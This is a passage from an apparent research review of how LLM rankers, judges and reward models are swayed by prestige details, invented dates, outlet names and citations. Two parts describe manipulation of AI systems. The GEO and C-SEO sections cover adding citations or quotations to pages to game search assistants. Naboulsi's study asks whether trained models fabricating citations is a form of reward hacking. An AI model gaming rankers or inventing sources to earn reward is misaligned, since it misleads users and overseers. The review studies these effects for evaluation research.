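The informative comparison is between the same papers before and after inflation, and it shows a gain of 2 points for the middle tier. Even a correct chance rate would be the wrong baseline, because the models already picked middle-tier papers less often than chance before inflation. With their real details, these papers were 30 percent of the candidates but received 20.8 percent of the picks, a ratio of about 0.7, so GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratios of 0.92 could be increases.

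### Did the picks move toward authority?

Jinadu and colleagues also checked whether the new pick had a higher authority score than the old one. It did in 68.2 percent of the changes after inflation but only 40.9 percent of those after the swap. They tested both figures against 50 percent.

If changes are random and each paper keeps one score, a move from paper A to paper B is as likely as the reverse, so 50 percent is the right baseline. But the manipulations alter the scores. For example, a model might ignore prestige and pick at random between an ordinary paper with a score of 0.6 and a paper whose score is inflated from 0.373 to 0.737. If the analysis uses the real score for the old pick and the manipulated score for the new one, a move to the inflated paper counts as a rise from 0.6 to 0.737, and a move away from it counts as a rise from 0.373 to 0.6. Every change would then count as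 a move toward authority.

The paper does not make clear whether the old pick kept its real score. About 4 percent of the changes after the swap were ties, which hints that it did. Ties would arise naturally if a model's choice followed one set of prestige details from one paper to another and the old pick was still scored on those details. In that case, 50 percent is too low a baseline for inflation and makes the 68.2 percent look stronger than it is.

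The same scoring has the opposite effect for the swap. Over half of the original picks were top-tier papers, so the model had few higher-scoring candidates to switch to. Even a model that followed prestige perfectly could fall below 50 percent, so the 40.9 percent is not evidence against a preference for authority. The tier shares are better evidence than either direction figure.

### Invented publication dates

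A date can be a legitimate sign of relevance, since someone who asks about current interest rates needs a recent page. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether rankers also favor newer dates when the text stays the same. They used 129 queries from two public search collections and seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced.

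A conventional search method first retrieved 100 passages per query, and the model reranked them in overlapping groups of ten. The experimenters then put an invented publication date before each passage. The last passage got January 1, 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier than the one below, so the top passage was dated 1926. The model then reranked the dated list.

The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the collection, and one passage moved 95 places. If the models had ranked by date alone, the list would have reversed and the average would have moved by 90 years, so they still relied mostly on something other than the date.

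It is unclear how much of even this small shift the dates caused. The top ten passages had the oldest dates, so any passage that replaced one of them was newer. Any reshuffling would therefore make the top of the list newer and the bottom older, the "seesaw" pattern that Fang and colleagues treat as a sign of recency bias. Some reshuffling was likely even without dates, because the second reranking started from a different order than the first. Repeating the test with the newest dates at the top, or with the same date on every passage, would have separated the effect of the dates from other reshuffling.

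In a second experiment, four open models chose between two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The experimenters then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. The models reversed between 8.9 percent (Qwen2.5 72B) and 25.2 percent (Llama 3 8B) of their choices. Chance is less of a concern because the temperature was 0, but any added text might tip a close choice. To check for this, the experiment needed a third round with the dates swapped. Marioriyad and colleagues provide better evidence that models respond to dates, because they swapped the dates on their pairs of stories and answers so that each text received both.

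### News outlets and political lean

Search assistants make a similar choice when they decide which page to cite. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave five models 1,340 questions about news events of 2024. Each question came with two articles about the same event, one from a left-leaning American outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. The model had to write an answer citing only one. Dai and colleagues tested the articles in both orders and repeated the whole experiment five times.

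Their measure is a signed effect for political lean:

citation preference = 100 × (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations)

GPT-4o's score of 9.15 means that about 55 percent of its citations went to the left-leaning article. To find the cause, the experimenters removed the outlets' names, then swapped them between the two articles. If a model responded only to the names, its score should fall to zero without them and change sign after the swap. If it responded only to the text, its score should stay the same in both tests.

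| Model | Names shown | Names removed | Names swapped | Due to the name | Due to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. If the effects of name and text simply add up, half the difference between the "shown" and "swapped" scores is the effect of the name, and half their sum is the effect of the text.

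Dai and colleagues conclude that the outlet's identity drives the lean and that swapping names almost fully reverses it. The first conclusion holds clearly for Llama and both Qwen models, and narrowly for GPT-4o-mini. It fails for GPT-4o, which kept more than half of its lean without the names and still leaned left after the swap. The articles' text may have affected the rankings for nonpolitical reasons, such as one article answering the question more directly. Human assessors found the two articles equally relevant for 94 percent of the 50 questions they checked, but small differences could remain.

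The models could recognise the outlets. GPT-4o identified an outlet's political side 99.8 percent of the time from its name alone, but 63.6 percent of the time from the article alone.

When one article was more relevant to the question than the other, relevance affected GPT-4o's score much more than the names did. The score rose to 24.44 when the experimenters wrote questions from the left-leaning article alone and fell to −6.65 when they used the right-leaning one, a difference of 31 points. Swapping the names changed the score by only 6 points.

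Six conventional search methods, given the same pairs of articles, scored between −2.8 and 1.6, showing little lean in either direction. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), however, found that the sites returned by both kinds of engine leaned left on average. The two results are compatible because Dai and colleagues supplied one article from each side, whereas a live search engine chooses from whatever the web offers on a subject, which may itself lean one way.

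### The same content under different names

If models recognize outlets by name, they may also favor some journals and shops over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of texts with the same meaning but different sources, asking which text was better by a standard such as journalistic quality.

Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on which sources were best. The preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 percent of its comparisons when the papers were about health, and 19 percent when they were about computer vision. The retailer BestBuy won 97 percent for electronics and 51 percent for groceries. The models seem to have learned what each source is good for, somewhat as a careful reader would, since a fixed preference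 for famous names can't explain these differences.

Other results were less sensible. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its full name, but only 53 percent under its handle on the social network X. Models also weighed an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the age itself or the founding date.

Khan and colleagues then tested the models on real news, using three articles from left, center and right outlets for each of 3,855 events. Switching the outlets' labels noticeably changed which articles the models selected, and the models chose articles from right outlets more often when those articles carried a left or center outlet's name.

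All these experiments chose the candidates for the model. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let 12 models search the web themselves for products, hotels and scholarly works. They compared items from different sites that met the same requirements of the user's request, and rotated the results so that every item appeared in every position. Each site *s* received a rating β, with 0 for an average site, and from it a preference score:

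τ = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

The constant ν reflects how often the model selects both items in a pair or neither. A τ of 0.15 means the model should select the site's items 15 percentage points more often than an average site's. Among the 12 most common sites, the median score was +15 points where a model significantly preferred a site and −18 where it avoided one. Ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, a similar site.

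These preferences could outweigh the request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better item from an avoided one, the model chose the worse item 68 percent of the time in the median case. It chose the worse item 2 percent of the time when the sites were reversed and 19 percent of the time when both sites were neutral.

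Part of this gap may reflect real differences between the items. An LLM judge checked the requirements using only titles and short extracts, so a preferred site's pages might have been clearer or more complete in ways the judge did not record. Song and colleagues therefore relabeled the same items with other sites' names. Every model, in every domain, selected an item more often when it carried a preferred site's name, which shows that the name itself affects selection.

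### Citations and quotations added to web pages

A website owner can add references more easily than acquire a famous name. In *GEO* (2024), Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether adding references makes a page more visible in search assistants. According to Jinadu and colleagues, the method adds citations, statistics, quotations or authoritative phrasing to a page, and the reported gains in visibility were up to 40 percent. That figure comes from an early generation of these systems.

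In another early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models web pages that disagreed on contentious questions. By contrast, these models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

*C-SEO Bench* (2025), by Puerto and colleagues, tested the edits more widely, on question answering and product recommendation, and found most of them largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the list of documents the model reads worked significantly better. This matters to anyone trying to game such a system, because a page's place in that list depends on an earlier retrieval step.

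Earlier evaluations had also tested edits on only one page at a time. In *C-SEO Bench*, the overall gains shrank as more pages used the edits. An answer can cite or recommend only a few sources, so one page gains largely at the expense of others, and a quotation is less likely to make a page stand out if all its rivals have one too. A large effect for a single edited page is therefore a poor predictor of the effect when many pages use the same technique.

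### Why the results differ

The experiments with names and prestige details mostly found effects, while those that added references to pages often found none. One likely reason is that names and prestige details are easier to compare. In Jinadu and colleagues' prompts, every paper had its venue and citation count in the same place. A quotation in the middle of a web page has no counterpart in the other documents, and the model has to pick it out from hundreds of words that are more relevant to the query.

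The studies also differed in how similar their candidate texts were. Khan and colleagues used texts with the same meaning, so even a weak preference for a source could determine every choice. Real web pages differ in how well they answer a question, so citations have less influence on the choice. Similarly, citations swayed the judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests most when the answers were equivalent. In Song and colleagues' results, however, a site's name could apparently outweigh a real shortfall in the text.

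The measures are not comparable either, because Jinadu and colleagues' 39.2 percent is a flip rate and Dai and colleagues' 9.15 is a signed effect. Measured by the share of top-tier picks instead, swapping prestige has an effect of about 20 points. That is still larger than the 6-point change in GPT-4o's score when outlets exchanged names, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures.

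Larger models were less affected by prestige details and dates, but Khan and colleagues and Dai and colleagues found that larger models had stronger preferences among outlets. A plausible explanation is that even a small model can respond to a date or citation count stated in the prompt, while a larger model is better at setting it aside in favor of the text. A model can prefer one newspaper over another only if it has learned about both, and larger models have learned about more newspapers. If so, invented dates would sway more capable rankers less, but falsely attributing a document to an outlet they prefer would sway them more. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of signal on the same documents and models.

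## Citations in human and model preference data

How a judge or ranker responds to citations depends on its training, probably including preference data. A reward model learns whatever sets the preferred answers apart, including features that nobody asked the raters to favor. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that reward models can prefer.

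A slight preference among raters can lead to cited answers always being selected. Suppose raters choose the cited version in 55 percent of pairs that are otherwise equal. The usual training loss is smallest when the reward model scores the cited version higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. That gap accurately reflects the votes, but a developer who uses the scores to pick the best of several otherwise equal answers will get a cited one every time.

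Raters often receive little guidance on how much citations should count. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) note that experimenters tend to leave the rating criteria open, especially for experts, and expect the reward model to learn them from the votes. Hou and colleagues therefore used the votes to estimate how much citations influenced raters, then did the same for LLM judges on the same pairs.

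### Researchers' votes and four LLM judges

Hou and colleagues needed datasets with cited answers and a clear human choice between two answers to the same question. Many datasets that should have contained citations did not, and the study ended up with two. SciArena provided 12,249 comparisons between answers from 23 models, with votes from 102 researchers. ResearchQA, whose questions come from survey articles, provided only 169 comparisons, all between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with votes from a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators.

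Four open-weight models judged the same pairs: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B. The first three are general-purpose models, and Skywork trained the fourth specifically to judge answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose a winner. The prompt listed relevance, accuracy, clarity and "appropriate use of citations" as criteria, so preferring one pattern of citations over another is not in itself a bias here.

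Besides the number of citations (*C*), length (*L*) and unique content (*U*), the full regression for SciArena includes citation diversity (*D*) and the average age of the cited works on a log scale (*Y*):

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁Δ*D* + β₂Δ*C* + β₃Δ*Y* + β₄Δ*L* + β₅Δ*U* + group terms

*P* is again the probability that answer A wins, and each Δ is A's value minus B's. Hou and colleagues rescaled each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation. For the LLM judges, an extra term accounts for the order of the answers.

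The group terms make this a mixed-effects model. The β coefficients, or fixed effects, describe patterns across the whole dataset, while the group terms, or random effects, allow for differences between groups. For example, a strong language model's answers can win more often whatever they cite, and length can matter more in one subject than in another. These differences are modeled as scattered around zero, which limits how much a few comparisons can affect the estimate for a group. As a check, Hou and colleagues ranked the 23 language models by their group terms for the human votes. The ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with SciArena's own leaderboard.

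### Citation diversity

Citation diversity measures how many sources an answer cites and how evenly it spreads its citations over them. Hou and colleagues calculate it as Shannon entropy:

*D* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. Take two invented answers that draw on the same four papers. The first cites each paper once, so every share is 1/4:

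*D* = 4 × (1/4 × log₂ 4) = 2 bits

The second has eight citations, five to one paper and one to each of the others:

*D* = 5/8 × log₂(8/5) + 3 × (1/8 × log₂ 8) = 0.42 + 1.13 = 1.55 bits

The second answer has twice as many citations, but they are less diverse. If it cited each paper twice, its diversity would also be 2 bits, and the two answers would differ only in count. Citing a new source usually raises both count and diversity, so when the regression holds diversity constant, an answer's extra citations tend to be repeat citations of sources it already uses.

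### What won votes on SciArena

The table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on a feature grew by one standard deviation. Results in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Feature | Humans | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
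| Age of cited works | (+0.7) | (−0.4) | (−0.4) | (−0.5) | (−0.6) |
| Length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| Unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

Researchers favored more diverse citations but fewer of them. The evidence for the diversity preference is weak. Its 95 percent interval runs from +0.1 to +3.5 points, and with five features in the regression, one result this close to zero could easily be chance. The evidence for the preference for fewer citations is stronger, with an interval from −5.3 to −1.8 points.

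All four models responded about three to four times as strongly to diversity as people did, but their responses to count differed. If an answer's lead on both measures grew by one standard deviation, as might happen when it draws on more sources, adding the two effects gives a small loss with human raters (−1.8 points), a larger loss with Skywork (−5.8), and gains with Llama (+5.4), Gemma (+6.6) and Qwen (+5.7).

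For Llama, Gemma and Qwen, length and unique content mattered more than either citation measure. Skywork was the only model that responded most strongly to the number of citations. It was also the only one with no preference for longer answers, which Hou and colleagues suggest may be due to its training as a reward model.

The intervals for the LLM judges may be too narrow, because the regression treats a judge's two verdicts on the same pair as separate observations. At worst, the intervals should be √2 times as wide, and every significant citation effect in the table would remain significant at that width. Most verdicts also stayed the same when the prompt changed. Asking the judges to reason step by step left at least 84 percent of verdicts unchanged, and telling them to ignore length left at least 97 percent unchanged.

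### Mismatched references on ResearchQA

ResearchQA's answers have numbered citations and a reference list, so the regression could include mismatches, such as a number with no entry in the list. It omits the age of the cited works because the references lack dates. Each additional standard deviation of mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning human votes by 10.1 points (interval −17.0 to −3.2). The estimates were +0.1 for Llama and −2.3 for Gemma, neither distinguishable from zero, and none of the four models showed a penalty as strong as the human one.

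A mismatch is visible in the answer itself, so the models' lack of access to the sources can't explain this gap. All four judges also marked answers down when the experimenters altered details in the reference list, so they don't simply skip it.

However, differences between the models may explain part of the human penalty for mismatches. Every comparison is between the same two models, and this regression does not control for which one wrote the answer. If one model produced most of the mismatches and also wrote weaker answers, mismatches would appear to reduce votes even if nobody noticed them.

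Human raters again preferred more diverse citations (+11.7 points) and fewer of them (−6.5). They also strongly preferred longer answers (+21.4), whereas SciArena's raters showed no such preference. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to the raters, the way each dataset was collected and the answers being compared. A reward model trained on one of these datasets would therefore learn to treat length differently from a model trained on the other.

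In both datasets, the human raters could open the cited sources, but the models could not. A rater who opened them might prefer an answer because its sources supported its claims. The regression doesn't measure support, so that preference would appear as an effect of citation diversity or count if well-supported answers also tended to have more varied citations or more of them. This is another reason to read the results as correlations. A stronger effect for a model than for people also doesn't show that the model gives citations more weight than a person with the same information would.

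### The public's votes and the researchers' votes

The papers that introduced Search Arena and SciArena also analyzed how citations relate to votes. *Search Arena*, by Miroyan and colleagues, covers 12,652 votes from members of the public on 13 models that search the web. *SciArena* covers 20,832 votes, more than Hou and colleagues used. Both papers estimate a strength for each model and add a coefficient γ for the difference between the two answers on a feature:

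| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (including contradicting ones) |
| Length | +0.334 | +0.141 |

When two answers are evenly matched, a one-unit lead on a feature with coefficient γ changes the chance of winning by about γ/4. For the number of citations, this change is about 5 percentage points on Search Arena and 1 percentage point on SciArena.

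The results for relevance help explain why the two platforms differ on the effect of citation count. On SciArena, supporting citations helped an answer about as much as irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it, so a count that combines them should have little effect. On Search Arena, supporting and irrelevant citations were both associated with more votes, as was the total number of citations. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect there.

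SciArena's initial raters were researchers with at least two publications and an hour of training, so they were probably better able to spot a poor source. Search Arena's irrelevant citations could also be hard to catch, because some pages were loosely related to the claim and some claims went only slightly beyond what the page said. These comparisons use only part of each dataset, about 800 conversations from Search Arena and 3,000 votes from SciArena, and both relied on a language model to decide whether a source supported a claim.

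On Search Arena, the public's preference for citations also varied with the type of question. It was strongest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging. This is consistent with the loss from adding references on Feuer and colleagues' benchmark, which has many technical requests. With the number of citations held constant, citing technical sites such as Stack Overflow was associated with slightly more votes (+0.073) and citing Wikipedia with slightly fewer (−0.071). After inspecting rejected answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough.

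### Why the sign changes

The number of citations has a positive coefficient in SciArena's own analysis and a negative one in Hou and colleagues' analysis of votes from the same platform. Both can be correct because they measure different things. A raw coefficient includes the effect of anything that tends to come with citations, such as length.

Ignoring length can reverse the sign of a citation's estimated effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose each extra citation lowers an answer's score by 1 point, every extra 100 words raise it by 3 points, and answers have 50 more words for each extra citation. An answer with one more citation then loses 1 point for the citation and gains 1.5 for the words. In a comparison that ignores length, the citation would appear to add 0.5 points.

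The published coefficients give a rough idea of how easily this could happen with real votes. Search Arena and SciArena appear to have estimated the effects of count and length separately. If *r* is the correlation between the two features, then adjusting count for length gives:

adjusted γ(count) = (γ(count) − *r* · γ(length)) ÷ (1 − *r*²)

This is exact for ordinary linear regression and approximate here. SciArena's coefficient for citation count turns negative when *r* exceeds 0.039 ÷ 0.141, or 0.28. A correlation that high is plausible because longer answers have room for more citations. Search Arena's coefficient would turn negative only if *r* exceeded 0.63.

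Length alone probably doesn't account for all of the −3.5 points, though. With a correlation of 0.5, SciArena's adjusted coefficient would be −0.042, or about −1 point. Hou and colleagues also held diversity constant, so their citation count excludes much of the benefit of new sources and mainly reflects repeat citations. Readers may find a paragraph cluttered when it cites the same paper five times, but not when it cites five different papers.

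The two analyses also used different votes, because Hou and colleagues excluded ties and answers without citations. Their regression assumes that each additional citation has the same effect on the log-odds, but an answer's first citation may help it while its fifteenth does not. Applying the regression to Search Arena's public votes would show whether the general public also penalizes repeat citations or only researchers do.

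### From votes to reward models

A reward model may learn something closer to the raw effect of citations or to the adjusted effect, depending on what else it can detect. Length is easy to detect, so the model can separate the effect of length from that of citations if the training data contain enough long answers with few citations and short answers with many. Whether a cited source supports the claim is much harder to detect without the source, so the model may reward citations instead.

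A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that traces a reward model's preference for citations to its training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where they studied other surface features, including length, structure, jargon and vagueness, in four reward models trained on the Skywork preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, they measured how often each feature appeared in the preferred and rejected answers, and how closely it tracked the human choice. They then edited answers to add a feature and measured how closely the reward models' choices followed it.

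If a feature correlates only weakly with the choices in the training data but strongly with the reward model's choices, the model has probably amplified a small imbalance. Bharadwaj and colleagues found imbalances in the training data from which the models could have learned to rely on such features. The same method would work for citations. A stronger test would be to train two reward models on the same votes, removing the citations from one model's training answers, and compare how they score edited pairs.

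*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for features that a reward model favors, without starting from a list of candidates. In 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, it found six, including "polished or prestigious language". An academic reference might count as such language, but the study did not test references separately.

Training a model to judge may change how it responds to citations. In Hou and colleagues' study, the Skywork judge penalized extra citations about six times as heavily as the Llama 3.3 70B judge (−12.8 points against −2.1), although its full name suggests it is based on a close relative, Llama 3.1 70B. The two models also differ in other ways, and although the judge shares the Skywork name with the dataset that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, that doesn't establish that it was trained on that dataset.

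A reward model's response to citations may also come from pretraining, when the underlying language model learns from a vast body of general text before any preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes some of the values that reward models favor to this stage, though it does not study citations. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) had models and people choose which sentences need a citation. Nearly all the models chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged "Citation needed" more often than people did, in two cases by over 25 percent. Ando and Harada suspect that the models learned the tag from Wikipedia pages in their training text. A reward model built on such a model could start with associations about citations that did not come from raters.

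### What training does to the answers

The last step is from preferences to the answers of the model trained on them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gave 900 questions on law, science and medicine to three families of open-weight models, each saved at four stages of training: the base model, a version trained on example answers, a version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the released model. The table shows the average number of citations per answer.

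| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| After example answers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| After preference pairs | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Released model | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

Training on preference pairs raised the number of citations by 53 to 75 percent in all three model families. This is consistent with the preferred answers having more citations, but Naboulsi did not examine the pairs. The models may instead have learned to write longer answers, or to follow instructions better, which could add citations because one of his four prompts asked for at least two.

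Many of the citations were fake. The odds that an answer contained at least one fake citation were about 10 times as high as for the base models after training on example answers, and 17 times as high after training on preference pairs. Most of the rise therefore came before the models saw any preference pairs.

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of citations and did not check whether the sources existed. It scored the released OLMo model's answer above the base model's in 86 percent of 3,600 pairs, and in 79 percent of pairs when he included only those whose citation counts differed by at most one. But this limit still allows pairs in which one answer has one citation and the other has none, and he concludes that the preference model mainly rewarded the number of citations.

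This preference model apparently learned from labels that marked trained models' answers as better than base models' answers, not from human votes. The result shows that citations alone are usually enough to distinguish the two kinds of answer, even for a model family absent from the preference model's training data. It doesn't show that a reward model in actual use rewards fake citations. Naboulsi thinks rewards may have taught the models to fabricate sources, but says proving it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

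## Judgement or surface heuristic

A judge that prefers a cited answer may be doing any of three things. On the support account, it assesses whether the source backs the claim. On the sign account, it treats a citation as a fallible sign of quality, much as a teacher might expect more of an essay with footnotes before reading it. On the form account, it reacts to the look of a citation, whatever the source is. The accounts predict different verdicts when an experimenter changes the citation:

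| Citation | Support account | Sign account | Form account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | No gain, or a loss | A smaller gain if the title shows the mismatch | The usual gain |
| Invented but plausible | No gain, because nothing confirms the claim | The usual gain, unless the judge notices | The usual gain |
| Damaged | A loss if the claim no longer leads to its source | A loss if the damage suggests carelessness | A loss only if the citation looks wrong |
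| Checkable, with the source in the prompt | The verdict follows the source | The citation matters little once the source settles the question | The usual gain, whatever the source says |

A judge without access to sources can assess whether they support a claim only to the extent that it remembers them. Shah and colleagues came closest to letting judges check this support by giving them the abstracts of the cited documents, yet a false line in a record still outweighed much of that evidence. That looks more like reliance on a surface cue than an assessment of support.

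Most experiments use plausible invented citations, which can't distinguish the sign account from the form account because both predict the same gain. Damaged and irrelevant citations are more informative.

### When a citation is evidence

Suppose that half of all answers are good, and that 60 percent of the good answers have a citation but only 30 percent of the bad ones do. These rates are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a cited answer is good is:

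*P*(good | cited) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67

The citation raises the probability from 50 to 67 percent, and the lack of one lowers it to 36 percent. Using citations this way would be sound inference even if the judge never opened a source.

The result depends on the ratio of the two rates, here 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. If 60 percent of bad answers also had citations, the ratio would be 1, and a citation would leave the probability that an answer is good at 50 percent. If 80 percent of bad answers had citations, a citation would lower that probability to 43 percent.

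How often good and bad answers contain citations can change after a judge's training ends. Developers who reward citations may get models that cite in good and bad answers alike, and Naboulsi found that trained models cited far more often than base models and were much more likely to invent a source. A judge that had learned the old rates would keep rewarding citations after they stopped being informative, and its verdicts would look just like those of a judge that reacts to form. An experimenter could tell the two apart by showing the judge graded examples in which bad answers have as many citations as good ones. If the judge treats citations as a sign of quality, it should then give them less weight.

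The same citation rates, 60 percent for good answers and 30 percent for bad ones, have a larger effect in pairwise judging. If exactly one of two answers is good and only one has a citation, the odds that the cited answer is the good one are (0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4) = 3.5, or a probability of 78 percent. A judge that always picked the likelier winner would choose the cited answer every time. Cited answers could therefore win nearly 100 percent of the time even if the judge treated citations as only moderate evidence of quality.

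A citation should matter less when the judge can assess the answer directly. If reading an answer leaves only a 5 percent chance that it is good, a citation that is twice as likely to appear in a good answer as in a bad one raises that to about 10 percent. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that answers with citations won many comparisons against equivalent answers without them, but none against more complete ones. The form account can also explain that result, because a small fixed bonus for citations would change only close calls.

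Equivalent answers are a problem for the view that judges prefer cited answers because they treat citations as a sign of accuracy. Two answers that make the same claims are equally accurate, so a citation in one can't be evidence that it is more accurate. A judge that has read both and still prefers the cited one must either value the citation for its own sake or be applying a rule of thumb where it doesn't hold.

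### References with wrong details

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou and colleagues corrupted references and measured the effect on model judgements. For each of 169 pairs from ResearchQA, they picked one of the two answers at random and altered its reference list. They changed the publication years to future years or to wrong past years, shuffled the words in each title, or swapped the links between entries. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork then compared each pair again in both orders.

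Future years, wrong past years and shuffled titles lowered the judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, depending on the judge and the change. Swapped links lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

None of these changes affected the number of citations or their position. A judge that registered only the presence of citations would have given the same verdicts, so the simplest version of the form account fails for these four models. A broader version could explain the penalty for shuffled titles, since a scrambled title looks wrong even to someone who knows nothing about the subject. Wrong past years are harder to explain this way, because "2009" is as well formed as "2019", yet every judge penalized wrong past years more than future ones, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. Each judge's penalty for future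 years was at least 5.9 points, so its penalty for wrong past years was at least 8.6.

The result for links counts against the support account. The judges penalized swapped links least, but swapped links do the most harm to a reader who wants to check a claim. Each one opens the wrong source, whereas a reader can usually still find a paper whose year is wrong. The judges could not open the links, and a web address often gives no hint of the page's title. The test was also smaller, with 126 pairs, because a swap requires at least two references. Even so, the judges mainly penalized faults visible in the text and largely missed one that usually can't be detected without opening the page.

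These results best fit the sign account, in which judges treat flawed references as evidence about the rest of the answer. Careful writers make fewer mistakes in their references, so a garbled reference is some reason to doubt the other claims. But the prompt also told the judges to assess "appropriate use of citations", and they may not penalize bad references without that instruction. Scrambling the same number of words elsewhere in the answer would show whether the judges react to damaged references or to any damaged text. Hou and colleagues leave open how much the judges' preferences depend on whether a citation is valid.

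The effects were large enough to reverse consistent preferences. Hou and colleagues looked at pairs in which a judge had preferred the answer they were going to alter, whichever answer came first. After they shuffled that answer's titles, the judge switched to the rival in at least one order in 36 to 46 percent of these pairs. With wrong past years, it switched in 37 to 67 percent. Some of these pairs were probably close calls that any edit could have tipped, and because the judge already preferred the altered answer, any switch had to count against it. The average losses are more reliable because the researchers chose which answer to alter at random, so accidental changes should roughly cancel out.

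### Old dates or false dates

The judges may have penalized wrong past years for being old rather than for being false. When a source is recent, a random past year is usually older than the true one. For example, if the true year is 2022 and the replacement is drawn from 1990 to 2025, 32 of the 35 possible wrong years are older.

Marioriyad and colleagues provide some support for this explanation, since their judges, including Gemma 3 27B, which both studies used, favored texts with a recent date. But those dates were for the texts being judged, not the works they cited.

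Natural citations provide evidence against a penalty for older sources. On SciArena, older citations had no significant effect on any of the four judges. The estimated loss was 0.4 to 0.6 points per standard deviation of age, and the widest confidence interval extended to a loss of 1.8 points. However, about 80 percent of SciArena's citations date from after 2019, with a median year of 2023, so randomly assigned years could produce much older lists than the judges saw there.

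The effect of old dates can be estimated roughly. Hou and colleagues measure age as ln(2026 − year), so changing a date from 2023 to 1990 raises it by ln 36 − ln 3, or about 2.5. If one standard deviation were 0.5, which is a guess, this would be a change of five standard deviations. At the SciArena rates, that would mean a drop of about 2 to 3 points, well short of the drop of 8.6 or more for wrong past years. But at the far end of the widest interval, the drop would be about 9 points, so old dates could still explain a large part of the penalty.

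A bias against old dates can't explain the penalty for future years, because a judge that only favored newer dates would have rewarded them. Implausible dates must therefore also lower an answer's score. The two effects could combine, with a future date losing points for being impossible and regaining some for being new. Alternatively, the judges may detect some false past dates more easily than future ones. The prompt doesn't give the current year, but a paper on language models dated 1994 is plainly out of place.

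An experimenter could separate the effect of a paper's apparent age from the effect of a false date by changing the date of a 2010 paper to 2004 in one version and 2016 in another. Both dates are wrong by six years, but only the 2004 date makes the paper look older.

Hou and colleagues say elsewhere that ResearchQA's citations have no dates, but they don't explain which years they replaced. If only some entries contained a year, the measured penalties come from those entries alone, and the penalty for a fully dated list could be larger.

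### True claims with invented citations

AuthorityBench, the test by Khurana and colleagues, pairs true and false claims with real and invented citations, with about 55,000 prompts for each of the four combinations. The prompts use 40 templates, ranging from "According to [source]" to a footnote. An invented citation has an author's name, a year from 1980 onward and one of 480 venues in four tiers of prestige. Half of the citations come from a different field than the claim.

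Three small models responded to the full set, and four others to a balanced subset of 15,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then labeled each response as a hallucination or not. The table gives the percentage of responses to true claims that Qwen3-8B labeled as hallucinations, and the direction of the change for false claims.

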